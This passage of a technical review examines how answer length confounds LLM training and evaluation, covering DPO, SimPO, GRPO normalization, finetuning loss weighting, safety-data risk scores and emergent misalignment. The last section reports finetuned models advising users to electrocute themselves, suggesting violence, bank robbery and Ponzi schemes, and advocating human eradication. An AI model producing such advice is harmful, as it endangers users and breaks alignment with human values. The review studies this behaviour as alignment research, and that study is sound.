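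Fewer studies report human judgments. Shen and colleagues trained a small auxiliary model to capture the length bias, then discarded that model before PPO. People preferred the resulting language model to an ordinarily trained one 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and its answers were shorter.

Tests with verifiable answers avoid the judge's biases. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* trained two language models with PPO and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. For Llama 3.1 8B, DIR raised average accuracy from the baseline's 62.8% to 66.2%, while a fixed length penalty lowered it to 61.4%. Three quarters of DIR's gain came from TriviaQA, where the baseline scored 33%, and without that test the gain shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.9. For the other model, an older Llama that had only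 had SFT before PPO, the gain was 3.6 points with TriviaQA and 3.5 without it, and came mostly from the benchmarks that test following instructions and finding errors in mathematical solutions.

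## Training objectives that divide by length

Training with a reward that depends only on whether an answer is correct can still make a model's answers longer or shorter. The formula that turns rewards into updates may weight long and short answers differently, regardless of any length bias in the reward model. If researchers then interpret the change in length as something the model has learned, part of their finding comes from the formula.

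### Sums over tokens in DPO

Although DPO has no separate reward model, it implicitly gives each answer in a preference pair the score

*β* × Σ log(*p*<sub>new</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>old</sub>),

where the sum runs over the answer's tokens. Here *p*<sub>new</sub> is a token's probability under the model in training, *p*<sub>old</sub> is its probability under the SFT model that training started from, and *β* sets the scale. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

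Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.02 in the chosen answer and by 0.01 in the rejected one, and *β* is 1. If both answers have 100 tokens, they score 2 and 1, a difference of 1. With the same per-token increases, the difference would be 3 if the chosen answer had 200 tokens and zero if it had 50.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter. They also argue that pairs with longer chosen answers contribute more to the update. This second claim is less certain, because length has two opposing effects and either could be stronger. The extra tokens enlarge the pair's update, but DPO weights each pair by logistic(−difference), where the difference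 is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, so overestimating the difference reduces the pair's weight.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives another explanation. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers usually have lower probabilities than short ones. If the chosen answer is longer, DPO tends to make it more likely, but if it is shorter, DPO mainly makes the rejected answer less likely, which doesn't necessarily favor short answers.

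Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO can make answers much longer than those in the preference data. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet a small model trained with DPO wrote answers that were, on average, about twice as long as those in the data.

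### DPO variants from 2024

Park and colleagues add a term to the difference in scores that DPO tries to increase:

*α* × (length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer).

When the chosen answer is longer, this term makes the pair look better separated than it is, so DPO learns less from that pair. DPO learns more from pairs whose chosen answer is shorter.

The regularized models wrote much shorter answers than ordinary DPO models, and their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, did not change significantly. At matched lengths, the regularized models had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. However, the ordinary models in this comparison wrote short answers because a high *β* had kept them close to the SFT model in every respect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length term.

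Another approach is to divide each score by the answer's length, which gives a difference of 0.01 in all three cases in the example above. Lu and colleagues considered this but preferred to sample tokens from the longer answer to match the number in the shorter one, because averaging smooths out differences between tokens.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, without comparing it to the SFT model. It also requires the chosen answer's score to exceed the rejected answer's by a set margin. Without the division by length, the model wrote longer but worse answers. Trained with SimPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.3% when trained with DPO and 26.0% before either. Some of the gain over DPO may come from the margin and from dropping the comparison to the SFT model.

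The DPO and SimPO answers differed in length by less than 1%, and both were slightly shorter than the original model's. DPO therefore doesn't always make answers longer. The training pairs here were the model's own answers, whereas Park and colleagues used existing datasets, which may explain the different results.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) shows that the division by length in SimPO's objective carries over into its gradient. All else being equal, each token in a long answer therefore influences the model's update less than a token in a short one.

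### How GRPO weights long and short answers

A similar division became controversial in GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025. For each question, the model writes a group of *G* answers. In training on mathematics, an automatic check typically gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. An answer's *advantage* is

*A* = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

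If half the answers are correct, correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Leaving out a limit on the size of each update and an optional drift penalty, GRPO then maximizes

(1/*G*) × Σ<sub>answers</sub> [(*A* ÷ *L*) × Σ<sub>tokens</sub> (new probability ÷ old probability)],

where *L* is the answer's length in tokens.

If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, GRPO penalizes each token by 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens, but by only 0.001 when it has 1,000 (ignoring the factor 1/*G*). Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favors short ones, because it reinforces each token more when the answer is short.

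*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) shows that this division doesn't follow from the goal of maximizing expected reward. The gradient of expected reward multiplies each answer's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so every token should receive the full advantage, regardless of the answer's length. The paper's corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the division by length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

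### R1-Zero's growing answers

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason, for example by checking its own work. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by length in the training objective may have caused part of the growth.

The Dr. GRPO paper compares the two methods by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition mathematics. Under both methods, answers initially grew longer as rewards rose. When rewards began improving more slowly, GRPO's answers kept growing, while growth under Dr. GRPO was limited. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. The paper presents these comparisons as curves, without a table of final lengths. The experiment also removed both divisions at once, so it can't show how much of the difference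 came from the length term alone.

Dr. GRPO can produce strong models. Liu and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 51.4% on the five benchmarks with answers capped at 3,000 tokens. Before training, the model had averaged 38.2% with the best prompt format. SimpleRL-Zero-7B, whose training code divides by length, averaged 46.6%, but the two models' training also differed in other ways.

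Liu and colleagues also compared the lengths of R1-Zero's answers to 500 mathematics questions with those of answers from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The lengths are in characters, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0× |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9× |

If the division were the main cause, we might expect wrong answers to have grown by a larger percentage than correct ones, but both grew by the same percentage. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because the model gets no signal in advance about whether its answer will be right, so pressure to write longer wrong answers could lengthen all its answers. R1-Zero also solved many questions that the base model had failed, and these harder questions probably raised the average length of its correct answers.

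The paper also gives evidence against treating length as a sign of better reasoning. DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's verify" before any reinforcement learning. On nearly half of the questions where R1-Zero sometimes reflected on its own work, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

Other researchers had also seen answers grow with PPO, whose formula does not divide by length. However, Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them did divide by length. Two of these belonged to projects that had reported growing answers, so those reports were not the independent confirmation they had seemed to be.

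In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) measured the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately while training Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, correct answers became only slightly longer, while wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. When they trained the model only on its correct answers, lengths stayed roughly constant.

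Dividing by length could explain this pattern, but so could other factors. The number of wrong answers fell during training, so those that remained may have come from harder problems. Training only on correct answers also removes the entire signal from wrong ones, not just its dependence on length. The model trained this way solved 54% of the test problems, compared with 71% for GRPO.

### When the same division shortens answers

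GRPO's opposing pressures can partly cancel out because the advantages within a group sum to zero. For this reason, Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the division's effect on GRPO fairly small in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026). They see a larger problem in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 method for stabilizing training.

GSPO replaces the probability ratios of individual tokens with one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Its gradient is therefore also divided by length. GSPO drops answers whose ratio has moved too far, and its usual settings drop more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favors the short ones.

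In a controlled comparison on a model that handles images and text, answers grew longer under GRPO but became much shorter under GSPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues corrected GSPO by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length, and called the result LUSPO. The table shows average answer length in validation and average accuracy on mathematics tests, with four tests for the first model and two for the second.

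| | GSPO: length | accuracy | LUSPO: length | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 | 37.3% | 3,940 | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 | 68.0% | 11,014 | 80.0% |

Removing the division made answers longer here but shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiments. This supports the idea that the division's effect depends on the balance between correct and wrong answers. Training data also affect length. When the researchers added harder mathematics questions to the image-and-text model's training set, answers grew longer even under GSPO. The accuracy gains may come from the extra length, from better-balanced updates, or from both.

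### Total-token normalization and the best length

DAPO, another 2025 method, divides by the total number of tokens in a group of answers to the same question instead of by each answer's own length. If the group contains 2,000 tokens, every token gets a weight of 1/2,000, whether its answer is long or short. Tokens still get less weight in questions whose answers are longer overall.

This normalization doesn't guarantee short answers or the best accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Qwen3-4B-Base trained this way averaged over 12,000 tokens per answer on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and scored 19.5%. With a length penalty that was stronger on easy questions, it averaged about 6,600 tokens and scored 24.7%. Medium-length answers had no such advantage on the harder 2025 competition, where the same model's accuracy rose with length over the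 whole range tested.

As responses grew longer, a model's most common answer was correct on more questions, even where average accuracy had stopped rising. Individual attempts also varied more around that answer, which offset the improvement. A longer response can therefore reflect better problem-solving while making any single attempt less reliable.

### A conclusion that survived a rerun

A training objective can also confound experiments that aren't about length. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on only their correct answers or only their wrong ones. They concluded that correct answers mainly help a model fit its training data, while wrong answers help it generalize.

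One piece of evidence was that limiting answers to 8,192 tokens hurt the models trained on wrong answers more. GRPO's division by length could produce this result by itself, since it favors long answers when a model learns only from wrong ones. Mu and colleagues therefore repeated the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO's objective.

With ordinary GRPO, the limit lowered the 2024 AIME score of the model trained on wrong answers by 1.5 points more than the other model's. On AMC23, an easier competition, the difference was 2.4 points. With the corrected objective, these gaps shrank to 1.2 and 1.7 points. Dividing by length may explain part of the original gaps, but most of each remained.

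Without the limit, the model trained on wrong answers went from 0.9 points ahead of the other model on the AIME to 0.5 points behind it. Gaps this small could be noise. The rerun covered only these two competitions, so the claim that training on wrong answers improves generalization remains untested under the corrected objective.

### The cost of removing the division

Dividing by length limits how much a single long answer can influence an update. Suppose the gradients from individual tokens are independent and equally noisy. A 1,000-token answer then contributes ten times as much variance as a 100-token answer if training sums the gradients, but a tenth as much if it averages them. Dr. GRPO's code can divide by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, but this scales all answers equally, so the longer answer still contributes ten times as much variance.

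This is an example of a wider trade-off between bias and variance. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes it for methods that estimate how good each step of an answer was. Using the full observed reward gives unbiased but noisy estimates, while relying on a learned prediction reduces the noise but can introduce bias.

Dividing by length can make training unstable. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The model's answers to the same question varied widely in length, so dividing by length gave them widely different weights. A model that already wrote long reasoning had less than half as much relative variation in length, and it trained stably with either GRPO's or DAPO's normalization.

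Removing the division may also slightly reduce accuracy. In the reruns by Mu and colleagues, accuracy without the 8,192-token limit was 0.4 to 1.8 points lower with the corrected objective than with ordinary GRPO. The drop appeared for both models on both competitions, but differences this small could also come from chance variation between training runs.

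## Length in the selection and mixing of finetuning data

In supervised finetuning, length affects how much each training example counts. It can also bias the scores that researchers use to choose examples.

### How much weight each example gets

Suppose half the examples in a training mixture have 100-token answers and half have 900-token answers. The short answers then contain only 10% of the answer tokens. Finetuning lowers the loss, which at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that token. If developers average the loss over all tokens, the long answers get 90% of the weight. If they average within each example first and then across examples, each half gets 50%, and a token in a short answer counts nine times as much as one in a long answer.

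*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), the report on a model for images and text, describes both options and a compromise with a single formula, which gives an example with *n* tokens a weight proportional to *n*^*α*.

| Weighting | *α* | 100-token half | 900-token half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Square root | 1/2 | 25% | 75% |
| Average over examples | 0 | 50% | 50% |

*Youtu-VL* averaged over tokens in most stages but switched to a square-root weighting for texts of up to 256,000 tokens, so that exceptionally long examples wouldn't dominate. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) also uses a square-root weighting, on the grounds that averaging over tokens favors long examples while averaging over examples encourages brevity.

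Whether the loss is averaged over tokens or over conversations may affect what a model can do after training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that finetuning in a single stage made the model markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs. Finetuning in two stages, with the loss averaged over tokens in the first and over conversations in the second, restored this ability and preserved the model's reasoning. The second stage also used longer training texts and a smaller batch size, so the change in averaging may not be the only cause of the improvement.

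Comparisons of data mixtures are hard to interpret unless researchers state how the data are weighted. Suppose two studies add "10% safety data", counted by examples, to task answers of 600 tokens, one using 30-token refusals and the other 300-token explanations. By tokens, the safety data make up 0.6% of the first mixture and 5.3% of the second. If the second model turns out safer, the explanations may be better training data, or they may have had more weight. The same ambiguity arises when researchers retrain a misaligned model on good examples that are longer or shorter than the bad ones.

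Averaging over examples can still give more weight to the kinds of task that have more examples. *MusTBench* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about music, has answers that range from single letters to long descriptions. It averages within each example and then gives each type of question equal weight.

Developers can also change the weighting accidentally. To save memory, they often use gradient accumulation, which splits a batch into smaller pieces and adds up the gradients before updating the model. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library used to average the loss within each piece. A 100-token and a 900-token example in the same piece would get 10% and 90% of the weight, but in separate pieces they would get 50% each. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports this problem and a switch to summing the loss over tokens, which weights all tokens equally. Hugging Face announced a correction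 in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation*. In comparisons made before the fix, the effective mixture may have depended on how the researchers split their batches.

Sorting examples by length can have a similar effect. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of speech models, points out that averaging the loss within each batch gives tokens more weight in batches with fewer tokens. Dividing every batch's total loss by the same constant avoids this. The paper also notes that an example's share of the weight in the loss may differ from its share of the update, because the training algorithm rescales gradients using their recent history.

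### Risk scores that favored very short answers

Finetuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, so researchers have looked for scores that predict which examples do the most damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed such a score in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* and found that, without correction, it favored very short answers.

The score uses two directions in the space of the model's parameters. The danger direction points from the original model towards a version finetuned on harmful answers, and the safety direction towards a version trained with DPO on safety preferences. For each example, the method computes the parameter update *u* that a single training step would cause, then calculates

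score = (*u* · danger direction) − (*u* · safety direction).

It does this for each weight matrix and adds up the results. A high score means the example would move the model more towards the dangerous version than towards the safe one.

To test the score, Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked examples from Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and formed five groups of 1,000, from highest to lowest risk. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on each group and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer. If the score works, this rate should fall from the first group to the last.

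| | Group 1 (highest score) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw updates | 13.1% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 16.9% | 0.6% |
| Updates scaled to equal size | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

With raw updates, the answers in the first group averaged only 12 tokens, and the third group did more than three times as much damage as the first. Sorting by length alone didn't identify the harmful examples either. The group with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, had the lowest attack success rate of the five groups, at 1.8%.

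Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the first and last tokens of an answer. The first token is hard to predict because the answer could begin in many ways. The token that marks the end is hard to predict in a short answer because the model predicts that the text will continue. If these two tokens each have a loss of 5 and all others a loss of 1, the average loss is 3 for a four-token answer and 1.2 for a 40-token one. In Dolly, answers of four to nine tokens had average losses between 2 and 12, while longer answers mostly had average losses between 1 and 4. Higher losses produce larger gradients, which inflate the score.

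Noise may also contribute. As in reinforcement learning, averaging over tokens evens out more noise in a long answer, so short answers could have larger gradients even if every token had the same loss. Recomputing the raw score without the first and last tokens would help separate the two explanations.

The correction scales the update for each weight matrix to the same size, so that only its direction matters. This widened the gap in attack success rate between the first and last groups from 12.5 to 68.7 points. However, the scaling also stops matrices with large updates from dominating the sum, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with length. The uncorrected score was tested on only one model and one dataset.

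The corrected score put the five groups in the right order in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. This somewhat overstates how reliable the score is, because it depends on which saved version of the model it starts from, and the researchers sometimes replaced their first choice when it failed to rank the examples well.

Instead of dividing out the size of the update, an earlier method called Self-Inf-N adds the logarithm of the answer's length to the logarithm of the squared gradient, which raises the scores of long answers. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B with examples from Alpaca, the highest-scoring group led to an attack success rate of 2.9% and the lowest-scoring group to 25.8%. A score can therefore include a length correction and still rank examples in the wrong direction.

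### Reasoning examples with long steps

Improbable first tokens also affect the selection of reasoning data. Developers often have several strong models solve the same problems, then train a smaller model on a selection of the solutions. One approach keeps the solutions with the highest average log-probability under the smaller model, on the theory that it learns best from text that resembles its own output. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* that this approach favors solutions with more tokens per reasoning step.

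The first token of a step tends to be improbable because the reasoning could continue in many directions. Suppose the first token has a log-probability of −3 and every other token has −0.5. A five-token step averages (−3 − 4 × 0.5)/5 = −1.0, while a 50-token step averages (−3 − 49 × 0.5)/50 = −0.55. The longer step looks more natural even though its tokens follow the same pattern.

The main experiment used 800 mathematics problems from the LIMO-v2 dataset. Four models each wrote five solutions to every problem, and each selection method kept five of the 20. Almost all the solutions were checked for correctness. The selected solutions had longer steps but were shorter overall, averaging about 9,800 tokens compared with 15,400 for the rejected ones. Someone who measured only total length would have concluded that the method favors brevity.

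Wang, Miao and colleagues tested two corrections. One leaves the first token of every step out of the average, so both steps in the example average −0.5. The other fits a regression that predicts a solution's average log-probability from three quantities: the average for first tokens, the average for all other tokens, and the share of tokens that are first tokens. It then subtracts the part predicted by that share. In the example, first tokens make up 20% of the short step and 2% of the long one, and the subtraction again leaves both at −0.5. In real data, the regression keeps some information from the first tokens that the simpler correction discards.

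The table compares both with the best uncorrected method, which averages log-probabilities within each step and then across steps. AceReason is a second, larger set of problems. Each figure is the average of six scores: accuracy on four mathematics tests and, for two of those tests, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts.

| Model trained | LIMO-v2: uncorrected | first tokens dropped | regression | AceReason: uncorrected | first tokens dropped | regression |
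|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.5% | 44.6% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 53.4% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.1% | 52.9% | 56.2% | 51.2% | 58.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8% | 72.8% | 76.2% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.6% | 40.6% | 45.4% | 34.6% | 42.4% | 46.0% |

Both corrections helped every model on both datasets. The paper reports average gains of 6.3 points for dropping first tokens and 9.1 for the regression, but its printed averages for AceReason don't match the individual scores. The recalculated averages in the table give gains of 7.8 and 10.7 points. The regression also raised accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, by 2.7 to 12.4 points for models trained on the LIMO-v2 solutions.

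It is less clear that step length explains these gains. One of the four source models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote longer steps than the others, and its solutions had much higher log-probabilities. The uncorrected methods therefore took most of their examples from that model, while the corrected ones drew on all four more evenly. This variety could improve training by itself.

Other selections from the same solutions help test this. All results below are for Qwen3-4B-Base trained on LIMO-v2 solutions. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so small differences on it mean little.

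| Solutions selected | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average log-probability | 15.8% | 59.4% |
| Highest average by step | 20.8% | 71.6% |
| Shortest | 20.8% | 71.2% |
| Random, evenly from the four sources | 24.2% | 73.2% |
| Longest | 26.7% | 77.8% |
| Highest with first tokens dropped | 28.3% | 77.8% |
| Lowest after regression | 28.3% | 77.4% |
| Highest after regression | 30.8% | 80.0% |

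Much of the benefit of correcting the two methods came from undoing harm, since both did worse than random selection when uncorrected. The solutions that ranked lowest after the regression also beat the ones that ranked highest without it, for all four trained models on all four mathematics tests. Choosing natural-looking solutions seems to matter much less than avoiding the original bias, whether the harm came from long steps or from relying on one source. Selecting solutions with matched step lengths from a single source would help separate these two explanations.

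Wang, Miao and colleagues consider total length unimportant here because also correcting for it slightly lowered most scores. But when they added total length to the regression, the estimated effect of the first-token share shrank by more than three quarters for two of the four source models. The two kinds of length are therefore hard to separate in these data.

### Training on the longest examples

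The good result for the longest solutions fits an older finding about ordinary instructions. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest answers among Alpaca's 52,000 examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model won 46% of comparisons against a model trained on LIMA and lost 28%. LIMA is a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had selected and written by hand.

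An AI judge's bias toward length could also have explained the result, so Zhao and colleagues tested for it in several ways. The model trained on long Alpaca examples and the one trained on LIMA wrote answers of similar length, even though LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long. In another test, prompts asked competing Mistral models for longer or shorter answers until their lengths were nearly equal (184 and 197 tokens in one comparison), and the judges still preferred the model trained on long examples. People told to ignore length preferred the Llama model trained on long examples to one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time. A less convincing test forced the competing models to write at least 150 tokens, which may have made them ramble.

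These checks make it unlikely that the judge's length bias explains the whole result, but the models date from 2023 and the study didn't examine safety. Later researchers used the longest examples as a baseline for other kinds of data, with very different results for safety.

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finetuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. Its own method, also called DataRx, favors refusals of harmful requests that the model doesn't yet refuse reliably. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks, with safety examples from two public datasets.

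| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, longest | 53.7% | 57.3% | 83.1% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, longest | 50.2% | 56.7% | 86.4% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

Adding the longest safety examples was worse than adding none in all six cases. But on BeaverTails, random examples were also harmful, and for two of the models they were worse than the longest ones. The examples that DataRx ranked highest usually had fairly short answers, and some of the lowest-ranked ones were longer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that length is not a reliable sign of a safety example's value.

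Many of the long answers don't refuse at all, which would explain why they fail more simply than the suggestion that a model's refusal behavior depends mainly on the first few tokens. In one low-ranked example, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe answer is a rambling story about a friend who enjoys eating bugs. Refusals are usually short, so selecting for length probably selects against them, whereas DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests. Comparing long and short refusals, with the same total number of tokens in each set, would show whether length itself matters.

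## Emergent misalignment and its apparent quick reversal

Finetuning a model on bad examples from one narrow field can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and several groups have reported that retraining on a few good examples quickly reverses it. In one of these experiments, the good examples were much longer than the bad ones, and the reversal was no longer permanent once the researchers equalized the lengths.

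### The standard test

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by finetuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated human eradication, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Finetuning on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports can have the same effect. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money.

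Most studies still use the test from the original work. The model answers eight open-ended, harmless questions, typically 50 times each, which gives 400 answers. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50 (*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

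The coherence condition keeps gibberish from counting as misalignment, but it can also hide misalignment. Suppose 300 of the 400 answers are coherent and 60 of those are misaligned, for a rate of 15% of all answers. If further training leaves only 100 coherent answers, 20 of them misaligned, the rate drops to 5%, even though one in five coherent answers is still misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), pushing a model's activations too far in a misaligned direction made so many answers incoherent that the measured rate fell, which could look like recovery.

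Eight questions are also a small sample. A model that always gives a misaligned answer to one question and never to the other seven scores 12.5%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues selected the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the misalignment rate was 6%, compared with 20% on the selected eight.

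### Forty good examples

The claim of quick repair originated at OpenAI. Researchers there took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and finetuned it on secure code. After 30 training steps, or 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0%. In the full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, la Tour and colleagues report that a few hundred benign examples are enough to restore alignment.

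In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a repair lasts. They had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question in a dataset of risky financial advice, which gave them 6,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They then finetuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, in three consecutive phases, using either unsafe, safe, then unsafe answers or safe, unsafe, then safe answers.

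Training changed only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter and left the original weights fixed. One version used the smallest possible adapter (rank 1), and the other used a much larger one (rank 32). Rao and colleagues ran the standard test repeatedly during training, with 50 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Misalignment rose sharply as soon as the bad training began, then fell within about 40 examples of the good phase. With the larger adapter, the drop was already visible after five training steps, the interval at which the researchers saved checkpoints. The model with the small adapter then stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on the bad answers again. This suggested that a brief repair could make a model resistant to later bad data.

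Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were significantly longer than the unsafe ones. They changed the safe answers to have about as many tokens as their unsafe counterparts and repeated the training. This time, the second round of training on unsafe answers misaligned the model again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

### How much the length control changes

The abstract of *An Emergent Mirage* states that rapid realignment largely disappeared once the lengths were similar, which goes further than the detailed results. The paper also describes repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment with similar lengths, so good training still worked. Rao and colleagues don't state how many length-matched examples the repair took. The paper therefore gives clearer evidence that the repair stopped lasting than that it became slower.

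Bad financial advice misaligned the model both before and after the lengths were equalized, so the control isn't evidence against emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues say their results don't imply the effect is absent.

Length could have affected the repair in several ways. Forty long answers contain more tokens than 40 short ones, so the model may have had more good text to learn from. Training on long answers may also have made the model give longer answers to the test questions, and a judge with a length bias might then have scored it as better aligned. The longer training answers may also have contained more warnings and explanations. Rao and colleagues write that their change preserved the answers' meaning, but they don't explain how they made it. If it removed warnings, the comparison changed content as well as length.

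Length less easily explains why a repair would be permanent. The second bad phase may have been too weak to undo the good one, since its short answers contained less text in total than the good phase's long ones. But the first bad phase used the same short answers and took effect almost immediately.

Length may also affect another of the paper's findings. Gradients were smaller in the good phases than in the bad ones, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that the model needs only weak updates to become safe again. If those runs used the original long answers, averaging the loss over more tokens would have evened out more noise, and this alone could make the gradients smaller.

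The main gaps are that Rao and colleagues don't report the average lengths before and after the change, or results from several random seeds. When Schreiber and Goldstein finetuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, three became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with the other. A single run that resists renewed misalignment could likewise be due to its seed.

### Crossing safety with length

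A better experiment would vary safety and length independently. Researchers would start with several misaligned models, trained with different seeds, and retrain copies of each on four kinds of answers to the same questions. The table shows how the misalignment rate should change if only safety or only length matters.

| Answers used for retraining | If only safety matters | If only length matters |
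|---|---|---|
| Short and safe | Falls | Stays high |
| Long and safe | Falls | Falls |
| Short and unsafe | Stays high | Stays high |
| Long and unsafe | Stays high | Falls |

The data in *An Emergent Mirage* cover the first three rows and lack only long unsafe answers. Such answers seem unlikely to make a model safer, so if they lowered the measured rate, this would suggest that the test result depends on the length or style of the answers.

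The experiment should compare the four groups once with equal numbers of examples and once with equal numbers of tokens. If long safe answers repair the model faster per example but not per token, the amount of text explains the difference. A further phase would test whether the repair lasts by training copies of every repaired model on bad answers again, some on short answers and others on long ones. Recording the length of the models' answers to the test questions would help show whether the judge's preferences affect the results.

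A fifth group, retrained on neutral text, would address another objection. Tennant, Timm and colleagues had also misaligned and then realigned models in *Emergent misalignment and realignment*. A commenter suggested that the last stage of training might have made the model forget the earlier one, and that general text unrelated to AI might have worked as well.

Other evidence shows that good data can reverse emergent misalignment, but it is less informative about speed or permanence. For *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Each prompt had a safe and an unsafe answer. After misaligning a model on one dataset, they retrained it on safe answers from each of the 12. In most cases, the misalignment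 rate on a broader set of 240 prompts fell to nearly zero, even when the retraining data covered a different subject and task from the data that had misaligned the model.

These datasets had 4,100 training examples each, so the result doesn't show that 40 or 120 would be enough. The reported filters covered alignment, coherence and near-duplicates, but not length. The instructions for the safe answers called for caution, evidence and referrals to professionals, which tend to add words. Because the answers are already paired, researchers could select pairs of similar length and repeat the experiment.

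### Mixing in benign data

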